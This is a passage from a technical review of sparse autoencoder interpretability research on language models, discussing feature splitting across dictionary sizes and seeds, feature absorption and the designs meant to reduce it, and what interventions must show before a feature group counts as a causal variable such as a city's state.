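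Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow partial matches, using optimal transport to distribute the energy of each feature in one dictionary over similar features in the other. In dictionaries with 64 features, trained on a tiny model of children's stories, they found two features from different seeds that were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's energy went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the second's total. The second feature covers nearly everything the first does and a good deal more, so a researcher who copied a feature group from one dictionary to the other by matching names would get a different set of cases.

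In dictionaries of 3,072 or 6,144 features trained on GPT-2 small and two other models, low-energy features accounted for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between seeds. The weakest features, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the total mismatch, while the strongest, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%. Features for rarely mentioned states are probably among the weak ones, so a Texas feature may be easier to find again with another seed than a Vermont feature.

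Peng and colleagues measured agreement on a larger scale, using embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table gives the share of features in dictionaries for Google's Gemini embedding model that had a match:

| Number of features | In a dictionary with a different seed | In one with a different sparsity | In every larger dictionary |
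|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

Changing the sparsity here means allowing 128 active features per text instead of 32 or 64. The test in the last column gets easier further down the table, because the smallest dictionary has to match eight larger ones, while the dictionary with 32,768 features has to match only two. Even so, seven in ten features survived growth from 4,096 to 131,072, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every feature splits. Common features were more likely to survive than rare ones. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA directions.

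These figures describe feature directions, but a variable could survive a change of dictionary even if many of its features don't. A group that represents Texas with three features in one dictionary and five in another may still have the same effect when a researcher swaps it.

### Most new features have little effect on the output

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, come closer to the question of effects. They took seven public dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which range from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features but have about the same number active at a time. For each dictionary, they counted the features active on more than one token in 10,000 (the representational count) and the features whose estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions exceeds a fixed threshold (the causal count). They estimated each effect by multiplying the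 feature's activation by the gradient of a measure of change in the output, which avoids a separate intervention for every feature.

As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the representational count grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the causal count grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. They attribute the slower causal growth to the limited number of directions in a layer that affect the output, which they call causal dimensionality. They estimate it at roughly 1,990 for this layer, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, with an uncertainty range of 545 to 5,130.

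If this is right, variables would be easier to build. Most of the features a larger dictionary adds would not affect the answer, so the group for State would not need to grow as fast as the dictionary.

The growth factor is less reliable than it looks. The starting count of 328 comes from the method, which sets the threshold so that exactly 2% of the smallest dictionary passes. The count then fell to 171 at 65,536 features before growing more than eightfold by the largest dictionary. The growth also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold a tenth as high, the causal count grew 21.4 times, faster than the representational count, and at three tenths it grew 12.3 times. Sarkar and Deka had decided beforehand that the growth should stay below tenfold at four or more of five thresholds, but it did so at only three. An appendix gives growth of 4.0 to 4.7 times for a range that extends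 down to a quarter of the threshold, which doesn't fit the 12.3 at three tenths.

Sparsity affects the result even more. In a set of dictionaries where the number of active features varied, the causal count rose from 328 to 28,801.

They suggest that the dip at 65,536 is due to splitting, and their reasoning applies to any method that selects features one at a time. T2 affects the output on every prompt about a Texan city, while D and H each affect it on only some of them. Their average effects may therefore both fall below a threshold that T2 passed. The group then appears to have lost a member when it has actually gained one. They could check this explanation only indirectly, because they had not saved the feature directions.

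The count also doesn't measure the number of variables. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one, which made nearly all features active, raised the causal count ninefold. In an artificial network, none of the learned features matched any of the 50 known causal directions. So the study supports the modest conclusion that the number of features with large individual effects grows more slowly than the dictionary at moderate to strict thresholds.

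### When there is only one sparse dictionary

Against the view that there are no canonical units stands a theorem that Peng and colleagues published in October 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions, with positive weights, from a fixed list of $M$. Under certain conditions, any other dictionary that also rebuilds every vector exactly is the same list in a different order, provided it meets one of these requirements:

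- it has $M$ features and uses at most $K$ at a time;
- it uses fewer than $K$ at a time, whatever its size;
- it has fewer than $M$ features and uses fewer than $2K$ at a time.

A smaller dictionary can therefore work only if some inputs take at least twice as many features to describe. Peng and colleagues call the directions in the original list atomic features.

One condition requires the directions to differ enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them nearly cancels out. Another, richness, requires every set of $K$ features to occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill the space those features span.

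Richness is hard to reconcile with variables, because a variable's values exclude each other. In the network with three colours and three shapes, $K$ is 2, so richness would require inputs that are both red and blue, and no such inputs exist. If a colour and its shape always have the same strength, nine combined features such as "red circle", used one at a time, can rebuild every activation vector exactly, so the six original directions aren't the only efficient description. For states, richness would require activation vectors that contain both Texas and California. A sentence comparing Dallas with Oakland might produce one, though this is easier to imagine for an embedding of a whole text, to which several places can contribute, than for the activation vector at a single city's name.

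Real dictionaries also have reconstruction errors and are probably smaller than $M$. For these, Peng and colleagues have only their weaker result about larger dictionaries, which guarantees the recovery of few of the atomic features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, although dictionaries recovered far more in simulations. The sparsity also has to be about right.

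When one feature implies another, as Dallas implies Texas, even the ideal dictionary isn't unique. Let $a_T$ and $a_D$ be the directions for Texas and Dallas. Leaving aside the rule that directions have length one, the following two descriptions of a vector are equal:

$$4a_T+6a_D \;=\; 7a_T+6\left(a_D-\tfrac12 a_T\right)$$

Both dictionaries have a Texas feature and a Dallas feature that are active on the same inputs, so the sum and largest-feature maps can still tell Texas from California. But if a researcher switches off the Dallas feature, the first dictionary leaves 4 units of Texas and the second leaves 7. Recovering when a feature is active is therefore enough to read a variable, but not to determine what happens when someone edits one of its features.

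### Can scaling bring the general feature back?

Peng and colleagues appear to contradict Dorrell about whether a dictionary can hold a general feature together with its narrower versions. The difference lies in what training penalizes. A penalty on total activation favours one combined feature, but autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features incur no extra penalty for using two, as long as that number is large enough.

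The experiments fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that responds to all words starting with "a". In a dictionary with 512 features, the best candidate was active on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 features, the figures fell to 24% and 34% as narrower features took over. With 131,072 features, they were back at 95% and 93%. But when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest one, the general feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. This suggests that the splitting was caused more by too strict a limit on active features than by the size of the dictionary.

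If so, the evidence against canonical units may result partly from the training settings. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation, and the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44 as dictionary size grew from 768 to 98,304. Both theories predict splitting under these conditions. Sarkar and Deka also held the number of active features constant. They consider this necessary for a fair comparison, but Peng and colleagues would expect it to make features merge and split.

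However, the embedding results may not carry over to language models. An embedding summarizes a finished text, while the activation vectors inside a language model also have to help predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest these activations as a natural next test. Their test on places also depended on embedding questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary of any size reliably detected the continent without the question.

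Someone who thinks granularity is a choice can accept all of this and still say that "Texas", "Texan city" and "Dallas" are each the right unit for some question. A dictionary that contained all three would settle which features exist, but a researcher would still have to decide which of them belong to the variable State. Someone who thinks the right granularity can be found would reply that this is a much smaller decision, because the researcher would be choosing among fixed units that others could find again.

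A direct test would use one layer of a language model and a fixed set of questions, some about the capital of a city's state and some about facts that differ between cities in the same state. The researcher would train dictionaries of 16,384 to 1 million features, with several seeds each, once with a constant number of active features and once with a number that grows with dictionary size. The researcher would then use the same procedure to build a group of features for State in every dictionary, selecting the features on some cities and testing them on others. To pass, an intervention on each group would have to change the model's answers about the capital without changing its answers about the city.

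If a right granularity exists, the groups should stop changing once the dictionary is large enough, and every seed should give the same features for Texas. If granularity is only a choice, the groups should keep dividing as the dictionary grows, and the divisions should differ between seeds. The members might also keep changing while the swaps continued to work equally well. That would favour the choice view about features, but it would be good evidence that State itself belongs to the network and not to any one dictionary. DAS could help check this, because each group's directions should then span roughly the subspace that DAS finds for State.

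## Second dispute: do a value's features cover every case?

A group of features for Texas might be the same in every dictionary and still miss some prompts about Texas. Obscure towns may be too rare to activate any feature in the group. Training can also make the group miss famous places. If the dictionary has a feature for Dallas, the general Texas feature may not activate on prompts about Dallas, because the Dallas feature's direction already includes Texas. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Researchers disagree about whether careful grouping can recover the missed prompts or whether the training has to change.

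### Why training leaves gaps

Suppose a network represents Texas and Dallas by perpendicular unit vectors $t$ and $d$, and its activation vector on a prompt about Dallas is $t+d$. As with the red circle, a dictionary can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways. Separate features for Texas and Dallas need a total activation of 2, while a single Dallas feature pointing along $t+d$ needs about 1.41 and leaves one fewer feature active. The dictionary still needs a Texas feature for towns that have no feature of their own, so the sparsest arrangement keeps that feature but turns it off on Dallas. The encoder can do this by taking the activation vector's dot product with $t-d$ instead of $t$. The result is about 1 for a small Texan town, whose vector is roughly $t$, and $(t-d)\cdot(t+d)=0$ for Dallas.

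Training can also get there gradually. If the Dallas feature takes over a share $\alpha$ of the Texas direction, the Texas feature has an activation of $1-\alpha$ on the Dallas prompt and the Dallas feature has to rebuild $\alpha t+d$. The total activation is

$$(1-\alpha)+\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$$

which falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 at the end. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, show that absorption lowers the total for any strengths of the two concepts. Chanin and colleagues give a similar proof, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it compares dictionaries within one narrow family. It doesn't show that the best possible dictionary has gaps.

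Autoencoders do learn such gaps. Chanin and colleagues trained one on artificial data with four concepts in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a second, broader one, the feature for the broader concept did not activate wherever the narrower concept was present.

On less regular data, the broader concept's feature activated more weakly when both concepts were present, but its activation did not always fall to zero. When the strength of the broader concept varied, its feature's activation was only 0.22 on inputs where both concepts had a strength of 1, and zero once the broader concept's strength fell to 0.75. The narrower concept can also occur without the broader one, as when "Dallas" is a person's first name. When this happened 5% of the time, the broader feature's activation fell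 from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both concepts.

Autoencoders without a penalty on total activation have a different incentive for absorption. If they can use only a fixed number of features at a time, absorption frees one for something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same gap in an autoencoder limited to an average of two features per input. Their data averaged slightly more than two concepts per input, so the limit was tight, and the result is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that general features return when the limit is loose enough.

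### What a gap does to the variable

Take a feature group for State with one feature each for Texas (T), California (C) and New York (N). The dictionary also has a Dallas feature (D), which the researcher has left out because it seems to be about a city. The table compares a dictionary with separate features to one with absorption, on the Dallas prompt:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
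| Activations | T = 1, D = 1 | T = 0, D = 1.41 |
| Value read from the group | Texas | none |
| Activation vector after setting the group to zero | $d$ | $t+d$ |

If the Dallas feature has absorbed Texas, the researcher can't remove Texas by switching the group off. Setting the variable to California adds the California direction to a vector that still contains Texas. If the model then answers "Austin", the researcher may conclude that it doesn't use the state on this prompt. An attribution graph would show the Dallas feature leading directly to "Austin", which looks like a memorized shortcut.

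Adding D to the group corrects the reading, but setting the state with that group also changes the city, because D carries the city too, as do the city features of a very large dictionary. To change only the state, the researcher has to know the Texas direction and subtract just that.

Absorption also misleads methods that group features by when they are active. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues treat strong exclusion between two features as a sign that they are alternative values of one variable. T and D are never active together here, but Dallas is a case of Texas, not an alternative to it.

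### First letters as a test

To measure gaps, a researcher has to know the right value for every case. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which is easy to look up and is itself a variable with 26 values. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. A linear probe is a simple classifier based on one direction in activation space. They compared each probe with the dictionary feature whose encoder direction was most similar to it, using public dictionaries from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

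No dictionary matched the probes. In dictionaries with few features active at a time, the letter features were usually right when they were active but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active, they responded to more of the right words but also to wrong ones.

One feature in layer 3 illustrates why some words are missed. It responds to words that start with S and scores 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. It is inactive on "short", where a feature for the various spellings of that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but its activation is about five times as high. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S feature usually does.

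The model uses the letter information in the "short" feature. When Chanin and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model's score for S, relative to the average of the other letters, fell by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, so the drop came from losing the letter information rather than the word itself.

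Chanin and colleagues also tried to set the variable by switching off the feature for a word's real first letter and raising the feature for a random new letter to its average activation. In layers 7 to 9, this edit often changed the model's answer when they used the best dictionaries, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. It also worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000. Absorption would produce both patterns, but the researchers didn't check whether the words on which the edit failed were the absorbed ones.

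### Measuring absorption

To count such cases across hundreds of dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues used an automatic test. For each letter, they first find the set of features that detect it. Feature splitting can give a letter more than one, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l, so they add a feature to the set if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the features in the set, and they estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer.

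A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a direction with cosine similarity above 0.025 to the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right.

Every dictionary they tested showed absorption. Shi and colleagues reported highest average rates of about 0.35. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, absorption also got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, in every design except Matryoshka autoencoders.

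Choosing a smaller dictionary can cause the opposite error. Shi and colleagues describe this error, called hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. For example, a small dictionary might have a Texas feature that has no gaps but also responds to cattle and oil.

Shi and colleagues criticize the measure itself. It depends on three thresholds set by hand by Chanin and colleagues, who report no estimate of how often it finds absorption where there is none. It covers a single task, and it stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt.

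Chanin and colleagues reply that a wide range of thresholds gives similar results. They add that their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction and cases where the letter feature activates weakly rather than not at all. This is a good defence against the charge that the thresholds were picked to exaggerate the problem, but it doesn't answer the objection about false positives.

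The similarity threshold of 0.025 is so low that two random directions in a space as large as Gemma-2-2B's exceed it about one time in nine. Most of the flagged features had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15, though, which are harder to explain by chance. A feature for a word could pass the effect threshold simply because the model has to know the word to spell it. Removing the probe's direction ruled out this explanation for "short", but the automatic measure doesn't repeat that step for each word.

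Rates also vary a lot between models. With ordinary autoencoders of the same sparsity, Jin and colleagues measured 14.7% in Llama-3-8B and 0.7% in Qwen3-8B, both at layer 20. Among the 26 letters in Gemma-2-2B, common letters had slightly higher rates than rare ones, though the trend was weak. If states behave the same way, Texas may have more gaps than Vermont, since more Texan places are mentioned often enough to have their own features.

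### Finding the absorbing features afterwards

If absorption only moves part of a value into other features, a researcher can restore the value by finding those features, but the usual way of building a group is unlikely to find them. In Chanin and colleagues' example of a letter with split features, adding the second feature raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. A feature that absorbs one word improves the score on only that word, so a rule that stops when the improvement becomes small will leave it out.

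One proposal is to compare features by their effects instead. T and D both add Texas to the activation vector, so switching off either should affect later features that respond to Texas. A researcher could therefore search for pairs of features that have similar effects but are never active on the same token. Observing the effects requires a second dictionary that doesn't have the same gap. If the second dictionary's Texas feature is also inactive on Dallas, switching off D changes only that dictionary's Dallas feature, so T and D no longer share an effect.

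An attempt on Gemma-2-2B, using public dictionaries for two layers, gave disappointing results. The pairs didn't split into two clear groups by similarity of effect, and some that looked like absorption scored high while others scored low. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others became active together on newly written prompts, although they hadn't in about a million prompts of ordinary text. Features for single words also produced false positives. For example, a feature for "Barack" and one for "Obama" have similar effects and can't be active on the same token, but neither has absorbed the other.

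Labels make the search much easier. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the probe's direction $p$ each active feature supplies:

$$\mathrm{share}_i=\frac{f_i\,(w_i\cdot p)}{x\cdot p}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $w_i$ its direction, and $x$ the activation vector. In the Dallas example with absorption, D has a share of 1 and T has a share of 0. A researcher with a list of Texan cities can train a probe for Texas, find the prompts on which the group is inactive, and see which features supply the missing direction. This method works well for State because such lists are easy to obtain, but like masks and DAS, it can't be used for a variable that nobody has named.

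### Nested dictionaries

Other researchers change the training so that fewer gaps appear. Matryoshka autoencoders, introduced in 2025, are the best known of these designs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain the method in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The researcher picks several sizes $m$, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the versions that use only the first $m$ features:

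$$\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert_2^2$$

Suppose T is among the first features and D comes later, so the smallest version contains T but not D. On the Dallas prompt, if T is inactive, this version rebuilds nothing and its squared error is 2. If T is active, it rebuilds $t$ and the error falls to 1. T's gap on Dallas therefore increases the loss, which counteracts the reduction from using one feature instead of two. This protection depends on the order of the features. If T and D enter at the same size, no version contains one without the other, and the loss adds no further penalty when T is inactive on Dallas.

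Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the early features more dependable by training repeatedly and keeping the features that contributed most to the model's predictions. This left a core of 197 features, whose encoder directions they fixed in new dictionaries. Doing so improved the scores for absorption and for RAVEL, the test that changes one fact about a city while keeping the others. But finding the core took seven training runs, and at the strictest sparsity levels the features became much harder to describe.

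### Trees and graphs

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each narrower feature a parent and allows the feature to be active only when its parent is. If Texas is the parent of Dallas, the gap cannot occur, because silencing T would also silence D. During training, the method moves inactive features to parents that seem to have too few children.

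The rule guarantees that a parent is active whenever its child is, but not that their concepts are related. Cao and colleagues found a feature for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was always active when a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The concepts are unrelated, and the time feature was only faintly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore add a loss at each level of the tree, which encourages a parent and child to point towards the same concept. On GPT-2 small, the trees had about as little absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders and rebuilt the activations better, but a large number of their features were never active.

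A tree also allows each feature only one parent. Dallas is both a Texan place and a city, and if the tree puts it under "city", nothing protects the Texas feature. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let a feature have several parents or none. In their dictionary of 30,720 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 features had a parent, and about a quarter of those had more than one.

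They also use the graph to repair absorption. They find the part of each child's direction that lies along its parents' directions and move it back to the parents. In the Dallas example, D points along $0.71t+0.71d$ and has an activation of 1.41. The repair raises T from 0 to 1 and leaves D as a pure Dallas feature with an activation of 1, so the sum is still $t+d$. Applying this repair once to an ordinary, already trained dictionary lowered absorption from 42.1% to 28.1% and left the reconstruction almost unchanged.

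This supports the view that researchers can repair a dictionary afterwards, but about two thirds of the absorption remained. One reason may be that Shen and colleagues only accept a feature as a parent if it is active on most of the inputs where the child is active. A Texas feature that is never active on Dallas inputs could not be chosen as the parent of a Dallas feature, so the method may miss the worst gaps.

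### Consistency across a batch

Jin and colleagues start from the observation that an ordinary sparsity rule looks at one input at a time. They add a penalty that looks at a whole batch. For each feature, they find the feature with the most similar direction, take the norm of each one's activations across the batch, and add the two norms. In an invented batch of 100 prompts about Texas, ten of which are about Dallas, the two ways of counting disagree:

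| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 1 on all 100 prompts | 1 on 90 prompts |
| Dallas feature | 1 on 10 prompts | 1.41 on 10 prompts |
| Total activation | 110 | 104.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 13.2 | 14.0 |

Total activation favours absorption, while the norms favour separate features. Jin and colleagues also multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, so perpendicular features incur no penalty.

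The guarantee holds only under a condition. In this batch, the norms alone would be lowest if D took over a quarter of the Texas direction, so they don't discourage slight absorption. Jin and colleagues checked the condition in a trained dictionary, and it held for 88.1% of the pairs with absorption. They acknowledge that the penalty may also suppress features that legitimately have similar directions. Neighbouring weekdays on a circle are a likely example.

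### Scores and costs

Jin and colleagues compared several designs on Gemma-2-2B using SAEBench's version of the absorption test, as did Shen and colleagues. Jin and colleagues trained 65,536 features on layer 12, with 100 active at a time. Shen and colleagues used 30,720 on layer 13, with about 50 active. The table also includes OrtSAE, which penalizes similar directions, and HSAE, another design with a tree. "Output preserved" measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activations.

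| Design | Jin and colleagues: absorption | Output preserved | Shen and colleagues: absorption | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 66.8% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 96.0% | 12.7% | 68.0% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 96.2% | – | – |
| Consistency penalty | 6.6% | 96.3% | – | – |
| Tree SAE | – | – | 5.1% | 66.3% |
| HSAE | – | – | 10.2% | 66.5% |
| Graph | – | – | 9.2% | 67.0% |

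All of these designs reduce absorption by more than half with little loss in reconstruction. Jin and colleagues' penalty preserves the model's output only 0.3 percentage points better than Matryoshka training, though they present this as its advantage. Matryoshka autoencoders explained the most variation in Shen and colleagues' test. The uncertainty ranges for OrtSAE and the consistency penalty overlap over five training runs, so it isn't clear which is better.

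The ordinary design scored 19.1% in one comparison and 51.4% in the other, so absorption scores from different dictionaries can't be compared directly. Shen and colleagues' dictionaries were sparser, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparsity makes absorption worse. But, contrary to that finding, Shen and colleagues also say that the Tree SAE's score benefits from having only 41 active features.

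Low absorption doesn't ensure a trustworthy hierarchy either. Shen and colleagues tested whether the link between each parent and child held on new text. Only about a quarter of the Tree SAE's links held, compared with more than 99% of the links to a single parent in their own graph. Shen and colleagues designed this test, and Cao and colleagues designed the one on which trees did best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either.

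For someone who assembles groups of features, the dictionary designs may matter less than the scores suggest. Shen and colleagues compared how strongly features for the 26 first letters change the model's answer when added or removed. With only the best feature for each letter, the graph dictionary had 21% more effect per feature than an ordinary one. The advantage fell to 5% with the two best features and below 3% with more. The ordinary dictionary contained most of the same control, spread over more features. The consistency penalty's small effect on RAVEL scores supports the same conclusion. Both tests used labels to select features, so they don't show that a researcher without labels would find the missing members.

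### Checking a group for gaps

To test whether a group for Texas is complete, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a case. Cases could include cities, rivers, universities and politicians. The group's value map should then give "Texas" on every case where a probe can detect Texas. If the group misses none of about 300 such cases chosen at random, the researcher can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of all such cases.

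Random cases are a poor way to find absorption, though, because the gaps occur where the dictionary has a more specific feature. A group can cover nearly every place in Texas and still miss Dallas, one of the most frequently mentioned. To find better cases, the researcher can take each feature outside the group whose direction partly overlaps with the probe's and test the group on the texts where that feature is most active. The researcher needs to list the results case by case, since an average would hide a single city that fails.

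A faintly active Texas feature may give the right value while most of the Texas direction lies elsewhere, so the researcher should also set the group to zero and run the probe again on what remains. If the probe still detects Texas, the missing part is either in other features or in the reconstruction error, which no feature group can include. Comparing the shares of the probe's direction that lie in each shows which.

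With the group off, the model may also still answer "Austin" for Dallas but not for Lubbock. The cause could be absorption or a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't involve the state. Chanin and colleagues' test on "short" suggests a way to distinguish them, which is to remove only the Texas direction from the remaining activation vector and ask again. If the Dallas feature had absorbed Texas, the answer should change, while a shortcut that depends on the Dallas direction should still lead to "Austin".

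## What an intervention must show before a group counts as a variable

Suppose a feature group for State has no gaps and a researcher can rebuild it from another dictionary. The researcher replaces its Texas activations with California ones, and the model answers "Sacramento". Researchers disagree about what this establishes. A swap that beats good controls may be enough for controlling the model, but explaining the model requires the group to behave like the variable in the causal model. One rule should set the group to any value, whatever values the other variables have, and the swap should work through the same route the model uses on ordinary prompts.

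On either view, a group needs more than a sensible name to count as a variable. Arora and colleagues set a cluster of neurons labelled "state capitals broad" to zero on the Dallas prompt, and the probability of "Austin" fell only from 96.5% to 94.9%. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's computation. For stronger evidence, they ask for controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways that could produce the same effect.

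### Changes of representation that preserve every variable

A causal variable should not depend on the coordinates a researcher happens to use. Zaghw and colleagues prove how far the coordinates can change without breaking the link between groups of features and variables. They start with a constructive abstraction in which each variable has its own block of coordinates, and consider a reversible change of representation $T$, which turns every pattern of activations into another. Every abstraction built on those blocks survives the change exactly when

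$$T=\sigma\circ D,\qquad D=\mathrm{Diag}\big(D^{(1)},\dots,D^{(B)}\big)$$

Each $D^{(b)}$ can be any reversible change inside block $b$, and $\sigma$ reorders the coordinates, moving each one only to a position that allows the same values. Any wider class of changes breaks at least one abstraction.

For example, suppose a block of two coordinates represents the days of the week on a circle, and a second training run learns the same plane with the axes rotated by 90 degrees. Monday moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A value map based on the angle now gives the wrong day, but if the researcher rotates the map too, setting the block to Monday means the same thing in both runs. The theorem assumes that both the value maps and the interventions are translated in this way.

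Zaghw and colleagues use the exclusive-or operation (XOR, written $\oplus$) to show what goes wrong when a change mixes blocks. XOR gives 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they are equal. Let $x_1$ be 1 for Texas and 0 for California, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the question is about the state's capital and 0 if it is about its largest city. (The states and questions are added here for illustration.) The new representation is $(y_1,y_2)=(x_1\oplus x_2,\;x_2)$:

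| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, largest city | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas, largest city | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| California, capital | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas, capital | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No information is lost, but State no longer has its own coordinate, since $x_1=y_1\oplus y_2$. In the old representation, writing 0 into $x_1$ sets the state to California. In the new one, the same edit copies $y_2$ into $y_1$, which sets $y_1$ to 0 for questions about the largest city and 1 for questions about the capital. The two variables can't have separate groups, because reading the state takes both coordinates and reading the question takes $y_2$.

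A particular variable can still survive a change that mixes blocks. In another example from Zaghw and colleagues, each variable is the XOR of the two coordinates in its block, and the change adds $x_3$, from the second block, to both coordinates of the first. If the first block holds 1 and 0 and $x_3$ is 1, the change flips the digits to 0 and 1, and the variable is still 1. The added value always cancels in the XOR, so the old value map still works. A translated edit writes a pattern that depends on $x_3$, but every such pattern has the intended value. A group for State might survive in the same way, although the theorem can't guarantee it.

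### Dictionaries rarely differ by a safe change

The theorem compares two representations with the same number of coordinates, but a dictionary with 16,384 features and one with 65,536 have different numbers. The theorem also requires the change from one representation to the other to be reversible. In the invented dictionary, T2 is 6 for both Dallas and Houston, while a larger dictionary has a separate feature for each city, so T2 alone doesn't determine which of the two features should be active. Each dictionary also fails to capture a different part of the activation vector, so neither set of activations fully determines the other.

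Dictionaries of the same size can fail too, and absorption causes this in much the same way as XOR. Suppose one dictionary has separate features for Texas and Dallas, while in another the Dallas feature has absorbed the Texas direction, so that State and City both depend on that feature. In the first dictionary, a researcher can set State to California and keep the city by replacing the Texas direction with the California direction and leaving the Dallas direction in place. The second dictionary may have no activation pattern for this, because rebuilding the Dallas direction alone would require a Texas activation of −1, and activations can't be negative.

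The theorem is more useful for dictionaries that learn blocks, if two training runs find the same blocks with different axes. Zaghw and colleagues tested a similar case on synthetic data, using autoencoders with two blocks of two coordinates each. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, four of which reconstructed the data well enough to be included. They then chose an edit in the reference and translated it into the others with maps fitted on shared inputs. The error after a translated edit was 0.009 to 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference. The conditions were favourable, since the architecture matched the process that generated the data and labelled examples identified the blocks. The theorem also assumes an exact abstraction, and no one has found one in a large language model. For ordinary dictionaries, researchers therefore have to test experimentally whether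 State survives.

### Strength beyond natural levels

Many successful swaps use activations that no ordinary prompt produces. Birardi and Paulo, for example, amplified the new state's features by a factor of 20 by default. Patel and colleagues tested their groups only by zeroing and doubling them, which doesn't show that a group can be set to another value.

Stronger interventions change more answers but can also damage the output, so counting only changed answers can make them look better than they are. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that adding a feature's maximum activation once changed the first token of the answer in 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the set of features. Adding five times the maximum raised this to between 30% and 68%, but the output broke down in 65% to 74% of cases.

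If a group needs a stronger intervention only because it is incomplete, adding the missing features should bring the required strength back towards 1. If the required strength stays high, the intervention may be working through a route that ordinary prompts don't use.

Copying activations from a real source prompt avoids extreme values, but the combined activation vector may still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural activations with those produced by three kinds of intervention: patching along the difference between two averages, editing with sparse autoencoders, and DAS. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, and this held even for methods that change the model's behaviour accurately.

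Testing State requires some departure from natural activations, because no ordinary text describes a Dallas that is in California. The paper therefore distinguishes harmless departures, in directions that later layers ignore, from those that switch on hidden pathways. A researcher can't tell the two apart by distance from natural activations, and so also has to check which pathway the intervention uses.

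### The best of several attempts

Birardi and Paulo counted a state swap as a success if any of seven combinations of feature groups worked. If each combination had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 52% of the time. Their random controls rule out luck as the main explanation, but the success rate of a single rule for setting the state would be lower than their 72.8%. A fair test would choose the rule on some pairs of states and measure its success rate on others.

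The choice of dictionary can also hide repeated attempts. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports the same steering test on 15 dictionaries trained on one astronomy model. All 15 beat a random direction of the same size, which scored 13.4%, but only two beat the difference between two average activations. Dictionaries with the same size and sparsity but different random seeds differed by up to 18.4 points, so reporting only the best seed could make a method look much better than it usually is. The dictionary that steered best rebuilt activations worse than average, so reconstruction quality didn't identify it. Only about a tenth of its features were ever active.

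### The part that the dictionary leaves out

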